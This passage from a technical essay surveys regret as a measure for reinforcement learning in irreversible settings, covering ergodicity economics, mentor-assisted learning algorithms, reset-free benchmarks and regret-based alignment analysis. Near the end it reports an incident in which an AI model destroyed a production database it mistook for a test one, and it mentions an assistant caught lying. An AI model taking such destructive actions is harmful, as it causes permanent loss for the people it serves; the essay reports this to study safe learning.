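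Peters also accuses economics of assuming ergodicity without checking it. In *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) reply that expected utility theory makes no assumption about processes over time. The theory ranks probability distributions, even for a one-time decision, and its classic justifications don't involve averages over time or over people. This seems correct, since an agent can value outcomes by their expected utility without believing that it will ever receive the average.

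Doctor and colleagues also give an example in which the option with the higher growth rate is clearly worse. Someone with $10,000 faces three rounds. Option A divides their wealth by 1,000 in every round, leaving a thousandth of a cent at the end. Option B multiplies it by 10 in each round with probability 0.9999, and otherwise by 10^(−200,000). Almost everyone would prefer B, which leads to $10 million with a probability of over 99.9%, but its rare disaster is so extreme that B has the lower growth rate. This reverses the delivery robot example by applying a long-run measure to a short run. Adding rounds doesn't solve the problem in general, because for any fixed number of rounds the disaster can be made rare and severe enough to recreate it. The example counts equally against logarithmic utility, which also favors A.

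The dispute has continued since. In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2023), Ford and Kay describe ergodicity economics as traditional growth maximization with a new "metaphysical justification", and argue that no general theory of decisions can leave out psychology. In *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty”* (2023), Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues respond that ergodicity economics makes different predictions from expected utility theory, and that laboratory experiments support those predictions. In *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics* (March 2024), Ford and Kay maintained that their criticism had still not been answered.

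In the best-known experiment, people chose between gambles in 312 rounds that changed their wealth additively and 312 that changed it multiplicatively. Lawson (2022) says in *Expected Growth Criterion* that the experiment reported strong evidence that people adapt their utility functions to the dynamics. Doctor and colleagues object that only ten randomly chosen rounds of each kind counted towards the payment, and that people may have been more cautious with multiplicative gambles because these are harder to assess. Even a flawless experiment on how people choose would not establish what a designer should want from an agent.

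Toda's charge of pseudoscience is based mainly on a lack of testable predictions. The charge goes too far, since he concedes that the formula for the risky share is testable. His more useful criticism is that growth maximization provides no solution for an investor who also earns and spends money along the way. An agent that has to pay for repairs or deliver returns each month has the same problem.

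### Regret in wealth and regret in growth

Whether the mean or the growth rate matters can depend on who owns the agents. Peters accepts averages over many participants if they share their payouts. Suppose 1,000 agents with separate coins stake everything and divide their combined wealth equally after each round. Luck mostly cancels out, and each agent's wealth grows by nearly 5% per round. Sharing only once, after 100 rounds, would work much less well, because most of the mean comes from runs that occur once in 62,000, and the group would probably contain none of them.

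Regret also depends on this choice. After 100 rounds of the coin toss without sharing, the two policies have the following regret, measured for each quantity against the constant stake that is best for that quantity.

| Policy | Expected regret in wealth | Expected regret in log wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Stake everything | 0 | 5.9 |
| Stake a quarter | 12,800 | 0 |

Measured in log wealth, staking everything has linear regret, about 0.059T. The game also becomes an ordinary bandit with stakes as arms, because each stake has a fixed mean reward regardless of what happened before. An agent that doesn't know the odds can therefore learn a good stake from a list with sublinear regret.

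Even then, a learner with sublinear regret can end up much poorer than the comparator. A regret of √T comes to 1,000 after a million rounds, or 0.001 per round. The learner's wealth then grows by about 0.5% per round instead of 0.6%, but the difference of 1,000 in log wealth makes the comparator richer by a factor of e^1000.

Using log wealth also changes how much regret exploration can cause. If tails took the whole stake instead of 40% of it, an agent that staked everything even once could be left with nothing. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so its expected regret would be infinite. Measured in wealth, the agent's loss on that bet could be no more than it had at the time.

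This kind of choice remains even when rewards have an upper limit. Suppose one agent always earns 0.9 per step, while another earns 1 per step in 91% of runs and nothing in the other 9%. Against a comparator that always earns 1, their expected regrets over T steps are 0.1T and 0.09T, so the second agent looks better however long the run. A designer who can't accept a 9% chance of complete failure has to account for that risk in the reward, or limit it separately, before comparing the agents by regret.

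## Regret guarantees with help from a mentor

An agent facing the two doors cannot guarantee small regret, because it has to choose without knowing which environment it is in. If it can ask a mentor who knows the answer, a single question reduces its regret to zero.

This help requires somebody who is available to answer and an agent that knows when to ask. An agent that always asks never becomes self-sufficient, but if it never asks, it faces the original problem. Plaut and colleagues therefore want both the regret and the number of questions to grow more slowly than T. They measure regret against the mentor's policy, m, starting from the same state as the learner. An agent that goes through the bad door has a regret of T − 1 if its mentor takes the good one, but no regret if the mentor would also take the bad one.

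The setting is a multichain MDP without resets. The number of states may be infinite, so the agent may never see the same state twice. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers and does not use rewards.

### Carrying answers over to similar states

If no state ever recurs, an answer is useful only if it also applies to other states. Plaut and colleagues describe each state by n numbers, which makes it possible to measure the distance between two states. Let q(s, a) be the probability that action a in state s avoids catastrophe. Their assumption, local generalization, is that for some constant C

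| q(s, m(s)) − q(s, m(s′)) | ≤ C × distance(s, s′)

Both terms concern state s, the first with the action the mentor would take in s and the second with the action the mentor would take in s′. An agent that uses the mentor's action for s′ in state s therefore adds risk at most proportional to the distance between the two states. For example, a doctor's decision about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should also be reasonable for a 3.1 mm spot. If the danger jumps at exactly 3 mm, the description of the state has to put the two cases far apart.

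Local generalization is not enough by itself. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the states, here the numbers from 0 to 1, into many sections. In each section, one of the two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and which one is safe can differ between sections.

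Suppose there are 10,000 sections, C is 1 and the run lasts a million steps. Each wrong action then adds an average risk of 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored, where it can only guess. If it guesses wrong half the time, its chance of surviving the run is about 1 in 77,000.

The mentor's policy in this example consists of 10,000 unrelated decisions. To exclude such cases, both papers assume that the policy belongs to a class that the agent knows and that has a finite VC dimension d. With two actions, d is the size of the largest set of states on which the policies in the class produce every combination of actions. The class of rules "brake if the obstacle is closer than x" has a VC dimension of 1, because x can be chosen to make a car brake or not brake at any single distance, but no x makes it brake at 20 meters and not at 10.

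The agent's next state must also be random enough. The probability that it falls in any given set of states must be at most 1/σ times that set's probability under some fixed distribution. Deterministic transitions can meet this condition only if they lead to at most 1/σ different states. Without this condition, d has to be the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes a learner may have to make when an adversary picks the states. That dimension can be infinite even for the braking rule.

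### When the agent asks

The algorithm needs a large but finite set of policies that approximates the known class. It gives each policy a weight, and at every step it does the following:

1. Propose an action at random, where an action's probability is the combined weight of the policies that recommend it.
2. Search a list of earlier states in which the mentor chose this same action. If none is within a distance ε, ask the mentor, take the mentor's action, and add the state and the answer to the list.
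3. Otherwise, take the proposed action.
4. With probability k/T, ask the mentor in any case and divide the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer by e, about 2.7.

Whether a situation counts as familiar depends on the proposed action as well as the state. If the mentor has always braked in similar states, a car that proposes to accelerate has to ask for help, however often it has been in those states. The agent takes a wrong action without asking only if the mentor took the same action in a state within ε of the current one. By local generalization, each such mistake adds at most Cε to the risk.

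### From a simple prediction problem to regret

Plaut and colleagues prove their result with three reductions, each turning a guarantee for one problem into a guarantee for a harder one.

The first starts with a learner that predicts the mentor's action at every step and then sees what the mentor would do. If some policy in the class always agrees with the mentor, this learner makes about d log T mistakes. An agent that asks the mentor at only k of the T steps, chosen at random, sees about one in every T/k of its mistakes. It sees about d log k mistakes, so it makes about (T/k) × d log k in total.

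The second reduction adds the rule about unfamiliar states, which limits the added risk of each wrong proposal to Cε, so the total added risk is at most Cε times the number of wrong proposals. The rule adds only a limited number of questions, because the agent can find only so many states that are all more than ε apart. In n dimensions, the number of such states grows like (1/ε)ⁿ.

The total added risk over a run has to go to zero, not just the average per step, because small risks add up. If each of T steps carries a risk of 1/T, for example, the average goes to zero as T grows, but the chance of surviving all T steps stays near 37%.

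If the mentor is perfectly safe, the total cannot fall during a run. It can still be smaller in a longer run than in a shorter one, because the agent knows T in advance and sets k and ε accordingly. With n = 1, for example, ε is 0.001 for a run of a million steps and 0.0001 for a run of 100 million.

The third reduction turns the bound on added risk into a bound on regret, without changing the algorithm. Let xₜ be the mentor's state at step t in a run of its own, and let sₜ and aₜ be the agent's state and action. The regret splits into two parts:

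state-based: Σ E[ r(xₜ, m(xₜ)) − r(sₜ, m(sₜ)) ]

action-based: Σ E[ r(sₜ, m(sₜ)) − r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The state-based part of the regret is the loss from being in worse states than the mentor would be in, which would remain even if the mentor took over. The action-based part is the loss from choosing worse actions than the mentor would choose in the same states. In a bandit, all regret is action-based. Behind the bad door, all regret is state-based, because the mentor could do no better there than the agent.

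The action-based part is easy to bound because rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the agent loses at most 1 for each wrong action. For the state-based part, Plaut and colleagues use the fact that the agent never observes whether something counts as a catastrophe. Its behavior therefore doesn't depend on how catastrophe is defined, and the bound on added risk holds for every definition that satisfies local generalization.

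For instance, one can choose any set of states and define a catastrophe as the agent's next state lying outside it. The bound then limits how much less often the agent reaches that set than the mentor would. Because this holds for every set, the agent's chance of being in any given set at each step differs from the mentor's by at most the total added risk. If this total is R, the agent loses at most R per step in expected reward by being in worse states, or RT over T steps. If R stayed at 10%, the bound would allow a regret of 0.1T, so it is sublinear only if R goes to zero.

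### How much the mentor has to do

With ε = T^(−1/(n+1)) and k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), the regret is at most of order

C × T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d log T + 1/σ)

and the number of questions has the same power of T. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first sublinear regret guarantee for multichain MDPs with infinitely many states. It answers a question that the 2024 paper left open, since that paper covered only the avoidance of catastrophe and not the collection of reward.

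The table shows what the bounds give for a million steps, without constants, logarithms, d and σ.

| Quantity | n = 1 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions for updating the weights (k) | 32,000 | 530,000 |
| Distance that counts as familiar (ε) | 0.001 | 0.28 |
| Questions in unfamiliar states | 1,000 | 280,000 |
| Wrong proposals | 32 | 1.9 |
| Total added risk | 3.2% | 53% |
| Regret | 32,000 | 530,000 |

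With one dimension, the agent asks for help at about one step in 30 and loses at most about 3% of the maximum reward. With ten dimensions, it asks at more than half of all steps and may still lose half the reward. The run would have to last 10⁸ steps with one dimension, and 10⁴⁴ with ten, to bring the total added risk down to 1%. A realistic description of a road or a patient would have far more than ten dimensions.

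The settings for k and ε are not quite optimal. Choosing them to balance the two kinds of questions in the same theorems would lower the exponent to 2n/(2n+1). This would reduce the regret from 32,000 to 10,000 for n = 1, but only from about 530,000 to 520,000 for n = 10. The number of questions also depends on how far apart the visited states are. Doubling the greatest distance between them multiplies the bound on questions in unfamiliar states by 2ⁿ, which is 1,024 for n = 10.

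Plaut and colleagues note that the high exponent also appears in a 2012 regret bound by Ortner and Ryabko for infinite MDPs in which the agent can recover from its mistakes, so it is not specific to irreversible environments. They suggest giving the agent a set of recorded decisions at the start so that it doesn't have to ask questions across the whole space.

### An advisor that is safe but not always right

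An agent that only imitates cannot find out whether another action would be better. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent learns which actions are safe with help from an advisor, and works out for itself which of those are best. At each step, the agent either acts or delegates to the advisor. When it delegates, it sees the advisor's action and the resulting state.

The agent knows the reward of every state but not the transition probabilities. It starts with N hypotheses, each specifying the transition probabilities and the advisor's policy. The advisor must never take an action that lowers the best achievable long-run reward, and in every state it must take an optimal action with at least some minimum probability.

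The algorithm is a variant of Thompson sampling:

1. At the start of each interval, draw a hypothesis from the current beliefs and adopt its optimal policy.
2. Before each action, check whether the advisor might take this action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, take it, and otherwise delegate.
3. Update the beliefs after every step, and discard any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

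The check in step 2 works because the advisor never enters a trap. If one of the remaining hypotheses is true, and the advisor might take an action under each of them, the action must be safe. At the two doors, an agent that draws environment A wants to go left. In B the advisor would never go left, so the agent delegates, and the advisor's choice reveals which environment they are in. Without the threshold in step 3, one far-fetched hypothesis in which an action is dangerous could make the agent delegate forever. But the threshold creates a small risk of discarding the true hypothesis.

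Kosoy measures regret against the optimal policy, so the agent can outperform its advisor. In the bandit with average rewards of 0.5 and 0.6, an advisor that picks arms at random meets both conditions, since no pull is a trap. Always delegating to this advisor would give an average regret of 0.05 per step, while Kosoy's agent eventually settles on the better arm.

The regret is of order (1 − γ)^(−3/4), and the number of delegations is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4) with high probability. For a horizon of a million steps (γ = 0.999999), that is a regret of about 32,000 and about 32 delegations. The regret is the same as for the imitating agent with n = 1, but the advisor steps in a thousand times less often. With a finite list of hypotheses, a few well-chosen observations can rule out all the wrong ones.

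The omitted factors are large, however. With 100 hypotheses, four actions, an advisor with a 10% chance of acting optimally, and recoverable mistakes that lose about 9 units of reward, the regret bound gives no useful guarantee until the horizon exceeds about 6 × 10¹⁴ steps, even if the theorem's unspecified constant is 1. Plaut and colleagues describe Kosoy's bound as linear in the number of states, but that number does not appear in it directly. They also object that computing the beliefs is intractable without strong assumptions, such as Kosoy's finite list of hypotheses.

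A safe advisor also needs more than caution. In the earlier example with a third action that gives 0.6 per step forever, the advisor has to know which door is good. A cautious person who doesn't know might take the third action, but this gives up the long-run reward of 1 behind the good door, so that person is not a safe advisor by Kosoy's definition.

### Asking for sample runs

A mentor's answer reveals an action but not its consequences. In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, Maillard and colleagues (2019) let the learner ask for roll-outs, which are sample runs from its current state, so it can see where an action leads without taking it. They study how much outside information the learner needs and when to use it.

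Like Kosoy's, this method assumes finitely many states. Its regret bound also depends on a rough measure of how bad an irreversible action can be in the MDP. Plaut and colleagues (2024) point out that this dependence makes both the regret and the number of roll-outs linear in T in the worst case. The roll-outs also have to come from somewhere, such as a good simulator or somebody willing to risk the real system.

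### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues drop the restriction to MDPs. Their agent, Mentee, considers every computable environment, as do the asymptotically optimal agents that eventually try everything. It resembles Inq, but where Inq would explore, Mentee lets the mentor choose the action. At all other steps, it takes the action that is best according to its beliefs.

Mentee has a prior over the mentor's possible policies as well as over environments. It defers to the mentor with probability

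β = Σ over m ≥ 1 of Σ over i from 0 to m − 1 of [ 1/(m²(m + 1)) × min(1, (η/m) × G(m, i)) ]

Here G(m, i) is the amount of information that Mentee expected, i steps ago, to gain from letting the mentor act for m steps. The constant η determines how readily Mentee defers to the mentor. Counting recent values of G as well as the current one makes the mentor more likely to stay in control for m steps in a row, which may be necessary to learn anything. The weights 1/(m²(m + 1)) ensure that β never exceeds 1.

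Cohen and colleagues use the same entropy argument as for Inq to prove that β goes to zero with probability 1. By then Mentee can predict what would happen if the mentor took over, and it would change its behavior if it expected less reward from acting on its own. They also prove that Mentee's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's if its horizon stays bounded.

This is a much weaker guarantee than small regret from a common start, because it compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over from Mentee's own history. At the first step, there are no earlier values of G to count, so β is at most about 64%. In front of the two doors, Mentee has at least a 36% chance of choosing for itself. If it has no idea which door is good, it goes through the bad one at least 18% of the time. The theorem still holds for these runs, because a mentor who took over after the bad door could do no better.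 Cohen and colleagues say that only Mentee's exploration is safe, and that Mentee may still destroy itself while exploiting false beliefs.

They tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid in which each cell contained a trap with probability 0.2 and a reward dispenser with the same probability. A dispenser gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 at each step, and a trap gave −30 per step forever. All dispensers were at least five moves from the start. The mentor was given the locations of the traps and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee wasn't given this policy and considered 15¹⁰⁰ possible ones, one for each way of assigning a set of allowed directions to every cell.

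Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than its mentor. It also earned more than three agents that had no mentor: Inq, Thompson sampling and BayesExp, which, like Inq, explores to gain information. Those three explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to its mentor at 6.7% of steps (± 2.5 percentage points).

The penalty is so large that this is mainly a test of avoiding traps. One trapped run out of 20 lowers the average by about 1.5 per step, twice the reward from a dispenser. Only Mentee had a mentor with information about where the traps were, so its advantage over the other agents is unsurprising. Its advantage over the mentor is more informative, although a mentor that moves at random is easy to beat.

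The mentor could instead watch the agent and block dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues prefer this if the mentor can recognize danger in time, because it interferes less with an agent that is doing well. But they expect that in complex environments, a mentor may avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because they are unfamiliar, and may not recognize the danger when the agent proposes them.

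### What these guarantees require

The result of Plaut and colleagues requires an exact measure of how similar two states are. The agent doesn't have to know C or how the measure works, but it must be able to find the distance to the nearest relevant example. In practice, this requires a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has. For example, two camera images of a junction may be nearly identical except that the traffic light is red in one and green in the other. If the detector treated them as similar, the car could apply the wrong answer without asking, and the limit of Cε on the added risk would no longer hold.

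The agent must also observe the full state and know a class of policies that includes the mentor's. Even then, the algorithm is impractical because, for a VC dimension of 5 and a million steps, it may have to keep weights for up to about 10³⁸ policies. Plaut and colleagues mention techniques that might avoid listing them all.

The mentor has to be competent, because a guarantee relative to a bad mentor is worth little. If a mentor would wreck the robot in 30% of runs, an agent that wrecks it equally often incurs no regret for doing so. The 2024 paper suggests that if nobody can provide an almost perfectly safe mentor for an application, it may be better not to use AI for it. Mentee may outperform its mentor, but of these methods for irreversible environments, only Kosoy's guarantees nearly optimal reward when the advisor is safe but mediocre.

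A mentor may also be unavailable. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an agent might then learn caution from mistakes that are bad but not catastrophic, as a person might become more careful about food after serious food poisoning. Their model does not cover this kind of learning, which would help only when a milder warning comes before the danger, unlike in the example of the two doors.

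## Measuring regret in experiments

A regret bound covers a whole class of environments, while an experiment measures one agent in one environment. To measure regret from a common start, an experimenter has to find out how much reward the comparator would collect, run both policies often enough to estimate their expected values, and start every run in the same state.

### What goes wrong outside a simulator

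In a small simulator, the experimenter can compute the best policy from the transition probabilities. Elsewhere, the best policy is usually unknown, so the experimenter has to use an estimate, such as the best policy anyone has trained so far. Even a small error in this estimate can change how regret seems to grow. Suppose the best policy earns 0.90 per step and the estimate is 0.88. A learner that earns 0.88 per step then appears to have no regret, although its true regret after T steps is 0.02T.

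A deployed robot also provides only one run. If an agent picks one of the two doors by coin toss, a single run shows a regret of 0 or T − 1, never the expected (T − 1)/2. Another run from the same state requires resetting the robot and its surroundings. *Leave no Trace* (2017) notes that in robotics this takes a hard-coded routine or a person, and neither can undo all damage.

Learners can be ranked by regret without knowing the best policy's expected reward. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, add up J(π\*) − J(πₜ) over the course of training, where J is a policy's expected reward in a test episode, π\* is the best policy and πₜ is the learner's best guess at time t. Since J(π\*) is the same for every learner, they leave it out and compare the learning curves directly. This shows which learner has the least regret, but not whether any learner has sublinear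 regret.

### Resets in benchmarks

Elelimy and colleagues argue that the standard benchmarks let agents recover from their mistakes. Atari games restart after every loss, and researchers split tasks that could go on forever, such as Minecraft or the simulated robots of the MuJoCo suite, into episodes for training. An algorithm can therefore do well on these benchmarks without facing a permanent mistake. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, add that a reset may replenish resources or rescue the agent from a bad situation, which breaks the link between the agent's earlier actions and its later observations.

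Some researchers object to tuning an algorithm's settings over complete lifetimes, because an agent with only one life could not know how each setting would perform over a lifetime before choosing one. Reporting only the best setting also hides failures. If an experimenter tries 50 settings and 30 of them ruin the agent early, readers who see only the best result never learn of those 30.

One reply is that episodic benchmarks still let researchers rank agents. Elelimy and colleagues concede that leaderboards may have to keep using expected reward, since their measure, deviation regret, does not rank agents. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning via Subgoal Curricula* (2021) says that real deployments are often episodic even where training with resets is unrealistic. For example, if a robot on a production line gets every part in the same position, an episodic test measures the performance its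 owner cares about.

But without resets, the ranking can reverse. Suppose two agents each do 1,000 maintenance jobs on a database. The fast agent earns 1 per job but has a 0.1% chance on each job of destroying the database, after which it earns nothing until a reset. The careful agent checks everything, earns 0.9 per job and never destroys the database. The table shows each agent's expected total reward and its regret against a comparator that earns 1 on every job.

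| Agent | Reward, reset after each job | Regret | Reward, no resets | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 999 | 1 | 632 | 368 |
| Careful | 900 | 100 | 900 | 100 |

Even without resets, the fast agent has about a 37% chance of finishing all 1,000 jobs without an accident, so a single run might not reveal the problem.

### Experiments without resets

Sharma and colleagues tested how much a standard algorithm, soft actor-critic, depends on resets. They trained it on two simulated animals, a running cheetah and a swimming fish, with resets every 1,000 to 200,000 steps. Performance fell sharply as resets became rarer. The cheetah's performance fell because the algorithm estimates the value of each state from the value of the next, and long chains of these estimates became unstable. Cutting the chain every 1,000 steps fixed this problem but did not help the fish, which has to move away from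 the target after reaching it before it can practice again.

The EARL benchmark has six robot tasks with a reset only every 100,000 to 400,000 steps. The table shows average scores, out of a maximum of 1, over five runs for three of the tasks: putting a mug in its place, closing a door and inserting a peg. The forward-backward method trains a second policy to undo the task, and VaPRL gives the agent a curriculum of goals.

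| Training method | Mug, final policy | Door, final policy | Peg, final policy | Door, average reward in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, rare resets | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| Forward-backward, rare resets | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| VaPRL, rare resets | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.57 |
| Standard, frequent resets | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

On the door task, the first two methods earned about the same reward during training, but only one produced a policy that can close a door. Sharma and colleagues explain that the standard algorithm is rewarded for staying at the goal. Regret over the whole run and regret of the final policy can therefore support opposite conclusions. On the mug task, VaPRL would have negative regret against the policy trained with frequent resets, which shows the danger of using an estimated comparator.

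Methods that learn to undo their own actions work only when those actions can be undone. For tasks where the robot can push an object permanently out of reach, Sharma and colleagues let the agent request help. Researchers also usually reset the environment before testing a final policy. *Reset-free Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2024), for example, trained a simulated four-legged robot without resets in its first experiment but reset it before each test.

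In *NEORL*, Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2024) measured regret within each run. Their algorithm extends the optimism of UCRL2 to continuous states and actions, and its regret after T steps is its total cost minus T times the lowest achievable average cost. They ran it ten times on each of seven simulated systems, from a pendulum to a soft robotic arm with a 58-dimensional state, with no resets within a run. NEORL approached the optimal average cost on all seven, and its regret curves flattened. None of the three alternatives they tried solved MountainCar, a task with sparse feedback.

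These experiments removed the resets but kept recoverability. The theory assumes that every policy keeps the system's energy V within bounds, so that on average

V at the next step ≤ γV + K

for some constants K and γ < 1. With γ = 0.9 and K = 1, a system that starts with an energy of 1,000 has an expected energy below 20 after 44 steps, whatever policy it follows. Together with random noise and continuous dynamics, this makes every policy's chain ergodic, with the same average cost from every start. The results therefore show that NEORL can learn without outside help, but not that it can avoid traps. They are also not a direct test of the regret bound, because the version in the experiments plans only a short way ahead.

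The longest runs lasted about 20,000 steps, probably too few to show the kind of failure that Elelimy and colleagues found in PPO over 20 million.

In another experiment, Sukhija and colleagues reset a pole-balancing system whenever the pole fell, and reported the number of resets separately from the regret. NEORL had the lowest regret and the fewest resets. The separate count is useful because their regret formula does not penalize resets.

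Benchmarks for continual learning, where an agent has to keep adapting, rarely test recovery from lasting damage. *Position* (2026), which argues that deployed agents should keep learning, calls the lack of benchmarks one of the field's main barriers and notes that current ones mostly add changes to existing tasks. *A Continual Offline Reinforcement Learning Benchmark for Navigation Tasks* (Kobanda, Maillard and Portelas, 2025) measures forgetting, adaptation and memory use in video-game navigation. Its agents learn from recorded data, so they can't damage anything while learning. Meinert and colleagues propose a benchmark with a single uninterrupted lifetime. They know of no published evaluation in which one agent has all ten properties they consider desirable for such a life.

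### Minimax regret over a set of environments

An experimenter may also want to know how an agent performs across many environments. The worst-case regret of a policy over a set of environments is its largest regret in any of them, and a minimax-regret policy makes this as small as possible:

min over π of max over M of [ V\*(M) − V(π, M) ]

Here V\*(M) is the best achievable value in environment M. In the two-door example, the minimax-regret choice is the safe action, which has a regret of 0.4T. Maximizing the worst-case reward instead can't distinguish between policies if they all fail in one of the environments, because they then have the same worst case. Minimax regret avoids this problem because an environment where even the best policy fails adds no regret.

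Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, ask how much it helps to prepare several policies and pick one once the true environment is known. In the doors example, two policies reduce the regret from 0.4T to zero. In their experiments, adding a second policy consistently brought the largest improvement. In a small grid world with seven possible layouts of holes in the ice, the best single policy had a regret of 1.00, and two policies reduced it to zero.

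All this depends on someone identifying the environment before the agent acts. If the agent had to go through a door to find out which environment it was in, the second policy would be useless.

Even finding the best single policy is NP-hard. The proof turns each clause of a 3SAT formula into one MDP and each variable into a state where the agent picks "true" or "false". A policy has zero regret in all the MDPs if and only if its choices satisfy every clause. KAPS, the exact algorithm by Lutz and colleagues, proved its single policy optimal within five minutes on 9 of 13 test problems, while an earlier exact method did so on 3. The regret figures are exact because every possible environment is a fully specified MDP with at most 501 states.

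### Estimating regret when the best policy is unknown

Some training methods use regret to choose what an agent practices. In unsupervised environment design, a teacher program searches for environments, called levels, where the agent's regret is high. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) explain in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that if the teacher and agent reach an equilibrium, and the rewards meet certain conditions, the agent can solve every solvable level.

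The teacher rarely knows the best policy for a level, so it needs a substitute.

| Method | Estimate of regret | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | A second agent's return minus the learner's | The second agent may be poor too |
| FARR | Return of a policy trained for that level, minus the learner's | Expensive |
| Positive value loss (PVL) | Average amount by which results exceed the learner's predictions | High where the learner does better than expected |
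| Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) | Learner's best return so far on the level, minus its predicted return | Low if the learner has never succeeded |
| Maximised negative advantage (MNA) | Best return that seemed possible during an attempt, minus the return achieved | High if the predictions are too optimistic |

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced PAIRED, which estimates a learner's regret by subtracting its return from that of a second agent. If the best possible return is 1, and the second agent gets 0.6 and the learner 0.5, the estimate is 0.1 but the true regret is 0.5. In the paper's experiments, training the agents themselves on estimated regret was less effective for learning complex behavior than training them on ordinary reward, perhaps because the estimates were so noisy. FARR avoids relying on a second learner, but *Solving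 Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that FARR has to train a new policy for every level it evaluates.

MaxMC can rank levels in the wrong order. Suppose a learner always gets a return of 1 on one level but predicts 0.8. On another level, which is solvable, it always gets 0 and predicts 0.1. MaxMC scores the first level 0.2 and the second −0.1, but their true regrets are 0 and 1.

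Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, found this kind of error in practice. They collected 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task, with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%. MaxMC rose slightly with the success rate, although true regret falls as success rises. PVL was weakly related to how much the agent could still learn from a level, but it was so noisy that it often gave high scores to levels the agent had already mastered. The likely cause is that the agent sees little of its surroundings and predicts its returns badly.

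They then scored levels by the agent's failure rate, using only levels they knew to be solvable, where failure rate is close to true regret. Training on high-scoring levels now worked well. It worked poorly when they included unsolvable levels, because the agent always fails on those, which gives them the highest score. A 100% failure rate means maximum regret on a solvable level but zero regret on an unsolvable one, so distinguishing the two requires knowing the best achievable result.

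Newer estimates address part of the problem. *TRACED* (2025) adds a term for errors in predicting the next state, which PVL ignores. Mead and colleagues proposed MNA, which selects harder levels than PVL or MaxMC and improved every method they tested. However, they exclude unsolvable levels by setting the score to zero wherever the agent has never succeeded, so a solvable level with maximum regret can also get zero. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still calls misestimated regret a fundamental challenge.

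Even exact regret can be a poor guide to training. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) shows that once the agent has reached the lowest possible worst-case regret, the teacher keeps choosing levels where regret cannot be reduced further. A teacher that could generate the two doors would keep presenting them, even if the agent still had much to learn from other levels.

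To evaluate an agent, Rutherford and colleagues sample 10,000 solvable levels, find those where it does worst, and test it on them again so that bad luck in the first test doesn't distort the result. In single-robot navigation, the training methods had similar average success over all levels but differed clearly on the worst ones.

### A deployment error that no reset could undo

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 destroyed a production database it had mistaken for a test database. Backups saved only part of the data, according to the Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026). The report calls the incident a lesson in the consequences of unrestricted permissions.

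In a test, wiping the database might have counted as one failed episode, or as no failure at all, since it can be a routine step there. The tester would have restored a copy and continued, which the developer could not do. A single incident also doesn't show how often the model makes this mistake.

A resettable test can still help estimate that frequency. The tester could run the agent on many copies of a system where the production and test databases look alike, and count how often it destroys the wrong one. The tester then has to treat the loss as permanent, as in the last two columns of the table for the fast and careful agents.

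### What a report of regret should state

A reader can interpret a regret figure only if the report gives the following information:

- The comparator and how the experimenter determined its reward. If this is an estimate, an error of 0.01 per step changes the regret by 0.01T.
- The start, and whether the comparator begins there too or is evaluated from the states the learner reaches.
- The horizon, in steps, along with any discount factor.
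- The number of resets, what triggered them and what they restored. This includes complete runs that served only to choose the algorithm's settings.
- The spread across runs, including the worst ones. A failure that ruins 5% of runs has a 60% chance of not appearing in any of ten.
- Irreversible losses, as a separate count, with the best reward still achievable after each.

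## Regret bounds in the analysis of AI alignment

An AI system is aligned, roughly, if it does what the people it works for want. If the reward expresses what they want, a bound on regret limits how badly the system can serve them. Vanessa Kosoy, who proposed delegative reinforcement learning, has built a research programme on this idea. But a regret bound for alignment would have to cover much more than the usual ones do, including recovery from mistakes.

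### What the bound would have to cover

Let W be the expected total of the intended reward and Ŵ the expected total of the reward that developers actually use in training. The regret that matters for alignment then splits into three parts:

W(c) − W(L) = [W(c) − Ŵ(c)] + [Ŵ(c) − Ŵ(L)] + [Ŵ(L) − W(L)]

The bounds for UCRL2 and its successors limit only the regret under the training reward. Regret under the intended reward also depends on how far the training reward undervalues the comparator's behavior and overvalues the learner's.

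The environment also contains people, and Kosoy points out that the memory of other agents makes an environment irreversible. Once a user has caught an assistant lying, the assistant cannot undo it. The comparator therefore has to start from the same initial state as the learner, so that regret includes the lasting damage the learner causes.

*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that training a system online gives only an average-case regret bound, which still allows individual errors, and that even one error is unacceptable in some settings.

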